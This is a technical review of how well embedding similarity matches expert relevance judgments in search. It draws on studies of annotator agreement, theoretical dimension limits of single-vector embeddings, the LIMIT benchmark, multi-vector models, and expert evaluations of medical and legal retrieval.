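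*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on TREC-DL 2019. Eight academics who study search regraded passages for its 43 queries, with two academics per query, without seeing the original grades. Fleiss' kappa for the original and new grades together ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 across four groups of queries. Reducing the four grades to relevant and irrelevant raised it to between 0.31 and 0.44. In one group, the two new annotators gave 89 percent of the passages the same two-way label but had a kappa of 0.47, which implies that one label was far more common than the other.

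### Whether expertise helps

Experts agree with each other somewhat more than other people do. In a 1967 experiment by Rees and Schultz, 153 people judged 16 documents for a diabetes research project. Agreement was 58 percent among medical researchers, 50 percent among medical students and 40 to 44 percent among medical librarians. From this and later studies, Saracevic concludes that experts are more consistent and stricter. He puts the typical overlap at about 30 percent and says it can reach 80 percent or more with high expertise and laboratory conditions. He offers these as hypotheses because the studies used different measures and tasks.

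A judge can also know the field without knowing what a question is for. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three groups of judges. "Gold" judges were experts in the search task who had written the questions, "silver" judges were experts who had not written them, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor question writers. Agreement between the groups was low. Replacing one group's labels with another's changed the scores and rankings of search systems slightly but consistently, and Bailey and colleagues warn that bronze judges may not be able to stand in for the experts. For an oversight tool, the reviewer who has to decide the case is the equivalent of a gold judge, while an outside lawyer who labels passages for a benchmark is at best a silver judge.

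### Does "expert relevance" survive the disagreement?

The notes that Parry and colleagues collected from their annotators suggest that, for at least some queries, the low agreement among three trained people came from different readings of the query rather than mere personal opinion. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), where kappa was 0.06, both annotators judged sensibly but had different readers in mind. One pictured someone whose brother or sister has cerebral palsy and who wants to know what to expect. The other pictured someone who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the specific types linked to the condition. This second annotator rejected nearly every passage.

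A clearer statement of purpose should therefore help, though it won't remove the disagreement. An oversight tool can often supply one, because the reviewer knows why they are asking. When Parry and colleagues gave the annotators fixed descriptions for three queries, agreement on the query that had caused the most trouble remained well below agreement on the other two. They concluded that the query's wording mattered more than the description.

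Search researchers instead argue that the disagreement mostly cancels out when they compare systems. Voorhees ranked 33 search methods in her first experiment and 74 in her second, and the rankings changed little when she used different assessors' labels. Parry and colleagues found the same with the new grades. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.88 and 0.90. At 0.9, two rankings put 95 percent of all pairs of systems in the same order.

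The comparison was less reliable at the top of the ranking. Some systems built on large language models lost several places under the new grades. Parry and colleagues also turned the new annotators' average grades into a ranking and scored it against the original labels, as they would a search system's ranking. It reached an nDCG@10 of 0.81, only slightly above the 0.78 to 0.80 of the best search systems. A system that scored much higher than the annotators might only have learned one assessor's habits.

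Stable rankings help a developer choose between two search systems, but they are much less useful to a reviewer with a single case, because the stability comes from averaging over many queries. When Robert Burgin compared four sets of expert and non-expert labels for 100 questions about cystic fibrosis in 1992, the average results hardly differed, but the results for individual questions often did. Voorhees found in 2001 that rankings also depend on the degree of relevance, since the systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the ones best at finding relevant pages in general. Assessors agreed on the single best page only 34 percent of the time. Oversight questions often depend on one decisive passage, so both limitations apply to them.

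A single expert's label is therefore weak evidence about a single passage. A large difference between similarity scores and expert labels across many questions is much stronger evidence, particularly if several experts labeled the same passages and differed less from each other than from the scores.

### Are the labels themselves wrong?

A more serious objection than disagreement is that human assessors may share the weakness of embeddings and reject passages that don't resemble the query. Benescu and de Jong (2026) make this case in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, using TREC-DL 2019. They had GPT-5.1 grade the passages on the four-point scale. Human grades averaged 0.79, while the model's averaged 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it.

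With reasoning, the model gave a score of 3 to 94 passages that the human assessors had scored 0. Benescu and de Jong examined these apparent false positives and concluded that the assessors were wrong about 89 of them and the model about only five. If they are right, a benchmark with these labels penalizes a system for finding relevant passages that the assessors missed.

Some of the 89 do look like plain errors. For the query "definition declaratory judgment", the assessors gave a 0 to a passage that defines the term as a court judgment on the parties' rights that doesn't order anyone to act.

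But Benescu and de Jong arrived at the count of 89 by their own judgment, and they were arguing that the labels were at fault. They leave a check by trained annotators to future work. They print all five of the model's errors but only 11 of the 89 cases they blame on the assessors, and some of those 11 are doubtful. In one, the query is about the life cycle of a flea, and the passage describes adults that lay their eggs on moist soil. Fleas normally lay their eggs on their host, and the printed part of the passage doesn't name the insect, so the assessor may have been right to reject it.

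In other cases, the grade depends on whether a passage must make sense by itself. The passage on goldfish growth refers to the fish only as "ones" and "they", and one on Charles de Gaulle airport begins with "It". Parry and colleagues found nine passages that the original assessors had graded 0 and a new annotator graded 3, and some had the same feature. A few of their annotators said they thought such a passage was relevant but couldn't mark it as relevant because it didn't make sense by itself. The climate-law experts had the same difficulty with the phrase "the minister". A low grade for such a passage can be deliberate, and it is reasonable if a language model will receive the passage without the rest of the document.

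The study is also weak evidence of how common label errors are. The 94 cases are about 1 percent of the roughly 9,300 query-passage pairs in the dataset, and Benescu and de Jong selected them because the model and the assessors disagreed as much as the scale allows. They didn't do the same check on smaller disagreements, or on passages that the model and the assessors might both have graded wrongly.

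Even if all 89 verdicts are correct, they don't show that similarity can stand in for relevance. The 94 passages had an average embedding similarity of 0.44 to their queries, compared with 0.50 for passages that both the model and the assessors graded 3. When assessors overlook relevant passages with low similarity, an embedding search looks better than it is, because the benchmark doesn't count those passages as missed.

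## Whether one vector per passage can capture expert relevance

A relevant passage may get a low similarity score because the model needs better training, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that some of these failures would remain however good the training. They start from the premise that people can define relevance in any way they like. Each definition determines which set of passages a search should rank first for a given question. But if every embedding has the same fixed number of dimensions (the length of its list of numbers), a search can put only some sets of passages at the top, whatever the query. Any search that stores one vector per passage would then fail to satisfy some definitions of relevance.

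QUEST, a benchmark of queries such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", has 325,000 documents, with 20 relevant to each query. Weller and colleagues count about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents. The benchmark's 3,357 queries test almost none of them. A searcher can create new sets just by joining unrelated conditions with "or".

### Sets that no query can return

The problem already appears in two dimensions, where vectors of length 1 lie on a circle and the two passages closest to a query are always neighbors on it. Suppose four passages lie around the circle in the order A, B, C, D. They form six pairs, but no query can return A and C, or B and D, as its top two results. Three dimensions are enough to return all six pairs, because the passages can sit at the corners of a pyramid with four equal faces, and a query halfway between any two corners returns that pair.

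Weller and colleagues prove a general version for n passages and sets of size k, with all vectors of length 1. They require that for every possible set of k passages, some query vector scores each passage in the set at least 2γ above each passage outside it. The number γ is called the margin. Without a gap between the scores, rounding or a small change in wording could reorder the results. The number of dimensions, d, must then satisfy:

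d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n, which is 6 for two passages out of four.

The proof is based on how many query vectors fit in the space. For two different sets S and T, some passage i belongs only to S and some passage j belongs only to T. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, while the query for T scores j at least 2γ above i, so the difference between the two scores changes by at least 4γ from one query to the other. That change can't exceed the distance between the two queries multiplied by the distance between the two passages. The passage vectors have length 1, so they are at most 2 apart, and the queries must therefore be at least 2γ apart.

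Because the query vectors are at least 2γ apart, balls of radius γ centered on them don't overlap. These balls all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the dth power of its radius, so the large ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ small ones. Each set requires a different query, so C(n, k) can't be larger than that. Taking logarithms gives the formula.

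For a million passages, sets of 100 and a margin of 0.1, the logarithm of C(n, k) is about 1,018 and the logarithm of 11 is about 2.4, so each vector must have at least 425 dimensions. For sets of 1,000, the minimum is 3,296. Large embedding models produce vectors with up to about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search engines usually keep fewer than 1,000. The address search has three relevant passages, and for sets of that size the minimum is only 17.

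### How much the margin matters

The 425-dimension example is flawed because no number of dimensions would be enough. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (2026), by Wang, Yin and colleagues, shows that if a search must be able to return every set of k passages, the guaranteed gap between relevant and irrelevant scores can't exceed about 1/√k in a large collection. At k = 100 this limit is about 0.1, but a margin of 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2.

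In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) asked how many dimensions it takes to reach the largest possible margin. For sets of k passages from a collection of n, a number proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient. For sets of 100 from a million passages, k log(n/k) is about 920, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. Going from a million passages to a billion raises the figure by only 75 percent, because it depends on the collection's size only through a logarithm. They see this as a reason why embeddings of about 1,000 numbers work for very large collections.

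S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that, by an older mathematical result, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to return any set of k passages from a collection of any size. Sets of 100 would need only 201 dimensions. This holds if any gap between the scores of the returned passages and the rest will do, however small. But with a million passages, the gap that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee for this arrangement has more than 1,200 zeros after the decimal point, and no practical search system stores numbers that precisely. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, cite a study by Okajima and Yoshida of the further limits that arise when a system rounds its vectors to save space.

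The limit on which sets of passages a search can return therefore applies once relevant passages must outscore the rest by a usable margin. It concerns returning every possible set without error. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which kinds of sets a model will miss, and that they have no bound for a search that may make some mistakes. Most oversight tools allow some mistakes, since they return more passages than the answer needs.

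### The LIMIT test

To see whether the limit affects real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents describes an invented person who likes fewer than 50 things, such as Hawaiian pizza and sports cars. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two documents are relevant. The relevant documents all describe people from a group of 46, chosen because 46 people form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give each query a different pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

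The table shows the share of relevant documents that each method found. The first six methods use one full-length vector per document. GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model, keeps a vector for each token.

| Search method | Top 100 of 50,000 documents | Top 2 of 46 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 8.3% | 29.5% |
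| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | 93.6% | 97.8% |

None of the single-vector models reached 20 percent recall in the top 100 results. Their ranking on LIMIT also has little to do with their ranking on BEIR, a widely used set of search benchmarks. Qwen3 scored highest of the six on BEIR and second lowest on LIMIT. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and the 46 documents in one prompt, so the queries aren't hard for a model that reads them together with the documents.

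BM25 did so well because the two relevant documents contain the item in the query word for word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent and Qwen3's by 39 percent. BM25 ended up below most of the single-vector models. They didn't repeat this test on the full collection.

### Too few dimensions don't explain the failures

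Weller and colleagues also tested the best case for embeddings, without a language model. They gave an optimizer the right answers and let it adjust the query and document vectors directly until every pair of documents was the top two for some query. This worked for 46 documents with 12 dimensions. The models that failed on the same 46 documents had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, so having too few dimensions can't be the reason they failed.

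When trained on the test queries themselves, an embedding model with only 32 dimensions found 85.5 percent of the relevant documents in its top two results, and one with 1,024 dimensions found 96.5 percent. Models trained on similar queries about other things found at most 2.8 percent in their top ten. The models could store the right answers but didn't learn a rule that worked for new queries.

Weller and colleagues used the optimizer's results in up to 45 dimensions to estimate that 1,024 dimensions could handle all pairs of about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions all pairs of about 250 million. These estimates extrapolate far beyond 45 dimensions and depend partly on how well the optimizer works. Five dimensions are enough in theory for all pairs from a collection of any size, but the optimizer already failed at 14 documents with that many. It used the InfoNCE loss, and Bangachev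 and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss succeeded with far fewer dimensions.

S and colleagues attribute much of the failure on LIMIT to two other causes, namely that the documents differ from the models' training data and that the similarity the models have learned doesn't match the task's definition of relevance. They report that further training can raise recall substantially, though single-vector models stay well behind multi-vector ones. Wikum and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B on 700 LIMIT queries until it got all of them right, but it found only 6.8 percent of the relevant documents for the other 300. Whether training helps much on LIMIT seems to depend on how it is done.

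### What the stored vectors would allow

LIMIT is artificial, so results on it can't show whether the same limit applies to real collections. Wikum and colleagues tested 20 datasets: LIMIT, seven from BEIR and the 12 subjects of BRIGHT, which range from biology to programming. BRIGHT counts a document as relevant if it helps to answer the question, which is closer to what an expert wants than a shared topic.

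They separated two things that a search needs. A query vector must exist that returns the right documents from the stored document vectors, and the query encoder, which turns a question into a vector, must produce it. To test the first, they embedded each collection once and left those vectors unchanged. Then, for each query, they used the relevance labels to look for the best query vector, ignoring the wording of the question.

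Such a vector q has to score every relevant document p above every irrelevant document n, which means that q · (p − n) must be greater than 0 for each pair. In the address search, with three relevant and five irrelevant passages, that makes 15 conditions. A ranking support vector machine (SVM), an older machine-learning method, looks for a vector that satisfies them all:

minimize ½|q|² + α Σ ξₚₙ, with q · (p − n) ≥ 1 − ξₚₙ and ξₚₙ ≥ 0 for every pair

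Here ξₚₙ measures how far a pair falls short of the required gap, and α sets the penalty for falling short. If every ξₚₙ can be 0, a perfect ranking exists. Otherwise, the method returns a vector that violates some conditions. Wikum and colleagues then searched with this vector, retrieved as many documents as were relevant to the query, and measured recall. A better vector might exist, so the measured recall is a lower bound on what the stored vectors allow.

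For 17 of the 20 datasets, that minimum was above 95 percent on the test queries. This was true for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, with 2,560 dimensions, and for DistilBERT, a much smaller model with 768. They also trained both models' query encoders on part of each dataset and tested them on queries held out from training. Recall exceeded 50 percent on only three datasets. The results for Qwen3 include:

| Dataset | Minimum the stored vectors allow | Trained encoder, training queries | Trained encoder, held-out queries |
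|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |
| BRIGHT, average of 12 subjects | 98.1% | 98.2% | 24.5% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 100% | 100% | 76.6% |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 97.6% | 93.4% | 19.2% |
| TREC-COVID (COVID-19 research) | 73.7% | 58.3% | 47.0% |

On BRIGHT, DistilBERT's recall was 95.7 percent on the training queries and 14.8 percent on the held-out ones. Increasing the number of documents returned to 100 raised recall, but on average it was still below the maximum the stored vectors allow.

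The high ceiling doesn't mean that the embeddings capture what makes a document relevant. When a query has only a few relevant documents and each vector has hundreds or thousands of numbers, some query vector will often separate those documents from the rest anyway. On LIMIT, DistilBERT's stored vectors allowed perfect recall, but the query vectors it produced found 0.2 percent of the relevant documents before any further training. The ceiling rules out a lack of room in the vectors as the explanation for poor results, but it doesn't show that any encoder could reach that ceiling from the words of a question.

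The low held-out scores may also reflect the training more than the limits of query encoders in general. Most BRIGHT subjects had fewer than 100 training queries, few enough for a large model to memorize. Wikum and colleagues used one training recipe and acknowledge that better encoders may exist. But developers of an oversight tool will often have similarly few expert-labeled questions, so the result is a fair warning to them.

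### A query encoder can be hard to learn

Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good query encoder can exist and still be very hard to learn. In their artificial task, a query is a list of keywords that are each present or absent, and every document has a code of zeros and ones. A hidden rule turns the query into a code by checking whether the number of keywords present from certain groups is odd or even, and the relevant documents are those with the closest codes. A small neural network can apply the rule perfectly. But adding a single keyword can change much of the code, so averages over many training examples contain almost no information about the rule. To do better than random guessing, a learner that uses only such averages needs a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the number of keywords. Under certain conditions, this limit applies to the usual way of training neural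 networks, in which each step averages over a batch. It doesn't apply to every training method, since a learner that examines individual examples can find the rule quickly by solving a set of equations. Wikum and colleagues also say their task may not resemble real searches.

### One vector against many

Multi-vector models did much better than single-vector ones on LIMIT, and three proofs from 2026 show that they have a real advantage in principle. A multi-vector model compares each of the query's vectors with every vector of the passage, keeps the best match for each and averages the results:

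S(Q, P) = (1/|Q|) Σ max(q · p)

Q is the set of query vectors, and P is the set of passage vectors. The sum is over the vectors q in Q, and each maximum is over the vectors p in P.

In June, Jayaram (2026) proved in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* that, for some collections with up to m vectors per passage, single vectors can reproduce the multi-vector scores only if their number of dimensions grows much faster than m. The number grows as a power of m, with an exponent at least proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the largest error allowed in a score. The best known conversion method needs an exponent proportional to 1/ε². In July, Jayaram, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised the lower bound on the exponent almost to that level in *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity*. An automated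 system based on Google's Gemini models found the July proof, and the researchers then checked and edited it.

Both results are about reproducing the scores, but a search only has to rank passages correctly. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, August 2026) shows that single vectors of moderate size can still rank every relevant passage above every irrelevant one in Jayaram's hard case. It also gives a case where single vectors of moderate size can't do this, in which a document is relevant if it meets all of m requirements, each of which it can meet in several ways. Single vectors then need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows no faster than m⁶.

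Keeping only the best match for each query vector helps when a query lists alternatives. Suppose a shopper wants something black or brown, made of denim or linen. One product comes in black denim, and another comes in black and brown wool. If a single vector has one number for each color and material, both products match two of the shopper's words and get the same score. A multi-vector query can have one vector for color and one for material. The second color then adds nothing, and the denim product scores twice as high. A single vector can avoid the tie with extra numbers for combinations of features, but in the hard case it would need exponentially many. Oversight questions can have the same form, such as when a reviewer looks for disclosures of an address or phone number to a courier or carrier, made without consent or after consent had expired.

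The collection in the proof is far larger than any real one. Even with two requirements, each document has more than 770 million yes-or-no features, and the collection contains every combination of them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore built a practical test called ANDOR, which contains 50,000 product descriptions, along with shopping requests that set seven to nine requirements. After training on the task, the multi-vector model GTE-ModernColBERT found about twice as many of the relevant products in its top two results as the single-vector models, and 58 percent more in its top 100. Jina Embeddings v4 can produce either kind of embedding, and when both kinds were trained together, its multi-vector version also found about twice as many in the top two.

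The Jina comparison is better evidence of a gap in what the two kinds of embedding learn than of a fundamental gap in what they can represent, though Agarwal and colleagues regard it as their strongest evidence of the latter. Each test request has exactly two relevant products, so by the 2k + 1 result, five dimensions would in theory be enough to rank them correctly. The multi-vector advantage also depends on the task. On BRIGHT, the trained multi-vector model that Wikum and colleagues tested had an average held-out recall of 17.6 percent, below the 24.5 percent of the much larger Qwen3.

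### Which premise fails in practice

In principle, vectors with a fixed number of dimensions can retrieve only some sets of passages, as long as the scores need a usable gap. Experts can define relevance in any way, but in practice a tool only has to return the sets that its users' questions pick out, not every possible set. For most of the datasets that Wikum and colleagues tested, the stored vectors made it possible to retrieve nearly all of those sets. In the address search, some query vector would very likely rank the processor clause, the definition and the exception above the other five passages, but the model maps the reviewer's question to a different vector.

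Broad questions with hundreds of relevant passages are a possible exception. TREC-COVID has about 494 relevant documents per question. Its stored vectors allowed a recall of at least 49 percent with DistilBERT and 74 percent with Qwen3, the lowest figures of all 20 datasets. These are lower bounds, so the true ceilings may be higher. Still, a lawyer who wants every document on a subject is more likely to reach the geometric limit than a reviewer who needs three clauses.

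Adding dimensions does not reliably improve specialist searches. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained models with embeddings of 32 to 28,672 dimensions. On web searches like those in the training data, longer embeddings kept improving the results, but by less and less. On unfamiliar tasks, such as finding statutes that answer legal questions or research papers that match long descriptions, longer embeddings usually helped but sometimes made the results worse.

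Some limits don't depend on the number of dimensions. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) proves that models that encode the query and the passage separately face a trade-off between giving paraphrases similar scores and telling apart texts that use nearly the same words to mean different things. For an oversight tool, a rule and its negation are an example of such texts.

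## What medical and legal experts found in retrieved passages

Proofs and purpose-built tests can explain why embedding similarity differs from expert relevance, but not how often the two differ in ordinary searches. Measuring that requires qualified people to read the retrieved passages. Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts judge passages and answers for 200 questions. Legal researchers have mostly used easier substitutes for expert judgment, such as checking whether a search finds the paragraphs that a court cited, so their percentages measure something different.

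### How the medical experts judged passages

Patients had asked half of the 200 questions on an online consultation service. The other half came from practice material for the US medical licensing exam and describe a patient's history and symptoms at length. Kim and colleagues searched 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, together with Wikipedia, medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians. They used MedCPT, an embedding model trained on PubMed search logs, because it was the most common choice in the 29 papers on medical RAG they reviewed. For each question, they took the 16 passages that MedCPT ranked highest.

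Each question had a reference answer that included "must-have" statements, the facts that a correct answer needs. Human annotators had marked these for the patient questions, and GPT-4o extracted them from expert-written explanations for the exam questions. Nine of the experts compared every passage with every must-have statement for its question, a total of 30,800 pairs. A passage fully supported a statement if a reader could infer the statement directly from it, and partially supported it if the reader also had to add an assumption or outside knowledge. A passage counted as relevant if it fully or partially supported at least one must-have statement.

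Under this rule, a shared topic is not enough to make a passage relevant. A general article about migraines counts as irrelevant if it contains none of the facts needed for the answer. A study that only contradicts the reference answer also counts as irrelevant, although a reviewer checking that answer would want to read it.

Two experts independently labeled each pair in a subset of 1,280 passage-statement pairs, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.757. Parry and colleagues had found kappas of only 0.31 to 0.44 for relevant-or-not labels on web queries. The medical experts probably agreed more because the must-have statements had already established what the questioner wanted, so the experts didn't have to guess. The alpha doesn't measure whether clinicians would agree on which statements are must-haves.

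### Most of the passages didn't support the answer

The table gives the results for the 16 passages per question. Its last row covers only the passage that MedCPT ranked first.

| Measure | Patient questions | Exam questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have statements with support in at least one passage (coverage) | 40% | 26% | 33% |
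| Questions whose first passage was relevant | 37% | 18% | 28% |

The top-ranked passage was relevant only somewhat more often than the average passage in the top 16, so a high rank was weak evidence of relevance. Tatar and Şener had also found similarity weak at ranking documents on the same topic.

Results were worse for exam questions on every measure. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the questions' detail, since a long medical history can draw the search away from the point that decides the answer.

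Gaps in the collection may explain some of the low coverage. The experts read only the passages that MedCPT returned, so they couldn't tell whether support for the other must-have statements was elsewhere in the collection. But the collection included standard textbooks and guidelines as well as PubMed, so it probably supported most of the facts that an exam answer needs.

Some errors came from confusing different meanings of the same words. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama-3.1-8B, one of two language models in the study, then described the character.

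Other passages, like the distractors in the address search, were about the right subject but didn't apply to the question. One patient asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time. Several of the retrieved studies used 400 mg as the standard adult dose, and GPT-4o answered that 400 mg was the safest dose. In another case, GPT-4o without retrieval judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25, which didn't fit the patient in the question.

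### What the models cited and got wrong

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answer every question with and without the 16 passages. When given the passages, the models also listed their references. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question, and Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant ones.

Both models were somewhat selective in which passages they cited. About 22 percent of the retrieved passages were relevant, compared with 41 percent of those GPT-4o cited, almost twice the rate expected from random choice. GPT-4o still left out about half of the relevant passages. Sources that weren't among the retrieved passages made up 10 percent of GPT-4o's references and 38 percent of Llama's. Kim and colleagues searched for these sources online and couldn't confirm 13 percent of GPT-4o's and 77 percent of Llama's.

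To identify the 2.6 irrelevant citations, the experts compared each passage with the must-have statements, not with the sentence that cited it. If GPT-4o added a true but inessential detail and cited a passage that supported it, that citation counted as irrelevant. The number of citations that failed to support their own sentence may therefore be lower than 2.6.

The other nine experts, all medical residents or clinical fellows, judged whether each statement in the answers was true. The table shows the share of true statements for each kind of source the model cited.

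| Source cited for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Source outside the retrieved passages | 96.4% | 85.0% |

The kind of source made little difference to how often GPT-4o's statements were true. For Llama, statements that cited irrelevant passages were true about eight percentage points less often than those that cited relevant ones. The passages may not have caused all of that gap, because questions for which the search finds good evidence may also be easier to answer. The experts agreed less about whether statements were true (alpha = 0.512) than about whether the cited passages supported them.

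The GPT-4o figures matter for oversight because a model that can answer a question without retrieval can write a true statement and attach an irrelevant passage to it. Checking whether the statements are true would then reveal very little about whether the search found relevant passages.

Retrieval slightly reduced the share of answers that contained no factual errors. GPT-4o's share fell from 68 percent without passages to 62 percent with them, a difference of 12 of the 200 answers. Llama's share fell from 39.5 to 38.5 percent.

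With retrieval, both models included fewer of the must-have statements that none of the 16 passages supported. Llama's share fell from 51.3 to 44.8 percent, and GPT-4o's from 64.2 to 62.1 percent. The statements were the same in both conditions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the drop. The passages seem to have distracted the models, especially Llama, from facts they would otherwise have mentioned.

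Retrieval helped when a passage supported a must-have statement and the model cited that passage. In these cases, the share of must-have statements included rose from 68.2 to 71.7 percent for GPT-4o and from 50.5 to 56.9 percent for Llama. This is weaker evidence, because a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite the source for it.

### How far the medical results apply

All the expert labels are for passages retrieved by one embedding model, MedCPT, from 2023. Kim and colleagues also tried BM25 and a small Qwen3 embedding model on five sets of multiple-choice questions, and no search method was consistently best. But they measured only the accuracy of the answers, so it is unknown how many of the passages retrieved by these other methods the experts would have accepted. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and newer models may cite more carefully or ignore distractors better.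 That doesn't affect the 22 percent figure, because neither model was used in the search that produced it.

*MedTutor* (2026) describes a system that produces teaching material from radiology cases. Three radiologists scored the research papers that the system retrieved for 50 cases, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.88. The system had generally identified the main topics of a case, but some of the papers didn't fit the clinical details. Language models gave the same papers an average of 4.20, which suggests that LLM judges can be much more generous than specialists. The radiologists' average can't be converted into a share of relevant papers, so it can't be compared with the 22 percent.

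That gap is a reason for caution about medical benchmarks that use LLM judges in place of clinicians. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers tested its search with 3,185 clinical queries. A Qwen model graded the retrieved passages from 0 to 6, and the developers checked its grades against those of a Claude model. Under the grading instructions, which *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026) reproduces, the judge gives four separate scores, one of them for whether the passage concerns the same clinical problem as the query. This should make the judge less likely to treat a passage as useful just because it shares the query's topic, but agreement between two language models doesn't establish that a midwife would agree with either.

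In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), clinicians reviewed the test rather than search results. A program had written questions about hospital patients, along with answers and lists of supporting facts from the patients' notes. The clinicians judged 84 percent of the questions clinically relevant and found that 88 percent of the fact lists supported the answer. Using the other 12 percent as an answer key could penalize a search for failing to find facts that don't support the answer.

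### Why a similar legal passage can be the wrong one

The relevance of a legal passage can depend on facts that its wording doesn't reveal, such as whose view it expresses. A court's judgment may set out a party's argument in nearly the same words as the court's own ruling, but only the ruling has authority. In *LegalPincite* (Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza, 2026), legal experts labeled paragraphs from judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union and rejected those that gave a party's arguments, stated the facts of a case or discussed a member state's domestic law.

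Jurisdiction matters similarly, because two US states' eviction laws may share most of their wording but require different notice periods. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) handled this in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* by searching only the statutes of the state each question was about.

De Martim (2026) explains in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that a law that amends another usually contains only the new wording. To find the text that applied on a particular day, a system has to apply the earlier amendments in order. A court can also change how a provision applies without changing its text, so even the current text may not show how the provision applies now.

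A passage can also depend on its place in the document. De Martim's example is an item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution that names "religious entities and temples of any cult". The item has no legal effect by itself because the words forbidding the government to tax them come earlier in the article.

De Martim concludes that similarity can't establish which law applies, because that depends on official acts such as enactment and repeal, and that legal search tools need an explicit record of those acts. The paper includes no measurements. Its argument is most convincing for repealed laws, because their text often contains no sign of the repeal, and an embedding can't recover information that the passage lacks. Jurisdiction is simpler, since a tool can store the state as a label and filter by it.

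Existing tests measure only part of this problem. The experts on EU law didn't reject a paragraph merely because the law had since developed. Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their test on Canadian case law, *CANLEGALRAGBENCH*, largely ignores dates and which courts bind which others. A lawyer who needs the law now in force would probably reject some passages that these tests count as relevant.

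### Near-copies in judgments and contracts

Lawyers who cite an EU judgment usually point to a specific paragraph, because one judgment can deal with several issues. The Bosman ruling on football transfers deals with at least four, including the free movement of workers and the date from which the ruling took effect. Rampisela and colleagues collected such citations, removed case names and paragraph numbers from each citing paragraph, and used the remaining text as a query. The task is to find the cited paragraph among about 472,000 candidates.

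Distractor strength was tested on 69 queries whose relevant paragraphs came from both the court's citations and expert labels. For about 67 percent of them, some other paragraph was closer in wording to the query than any relevant one.

The test measured similarity by word overlap instead of embeddings, using ROUGE-L recall. This is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between, divided by the number of words in the query. For example, five of the six words in the query "staff may share addresses with couriers" appear in the same order in the passage "staff may not share customer addresses with other customers", so the passage scores 0.83. The definition "carriers are processors" scores 0 against the same query, although a reviewer would need it.

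Rampisela and colleagues treated every paragraph without a relevant label as non-relevant, including those that no expert had read, so the 67 percent is also not a count of paragraphs that experts rejected. Each query has only a few relevant paragraphs but hundreds of thousands of others, and a single near-copy anywhere in the collection is enough to count toward the 67 percent.

A search can still find a relevant paragraph when a distractor is closer to the query. BM25 put at least one relevant paragraph in its top ten for 79 percent of the 9,706 queries in the same part of the dataset.

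Expert labels from a 2023 study by Olsen and others provide some direct evidence about embeddings. Two legal experts read the ten paragraphs that a dense search had ranked highest for each query and checked whether each paragraph contained the same rule as the query, either word for word or in a different or fuller version. At least one expert answered yes for 72 percent of the query-paragraph pairs. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42 for the labels as Rampisela and colleagues combined them.

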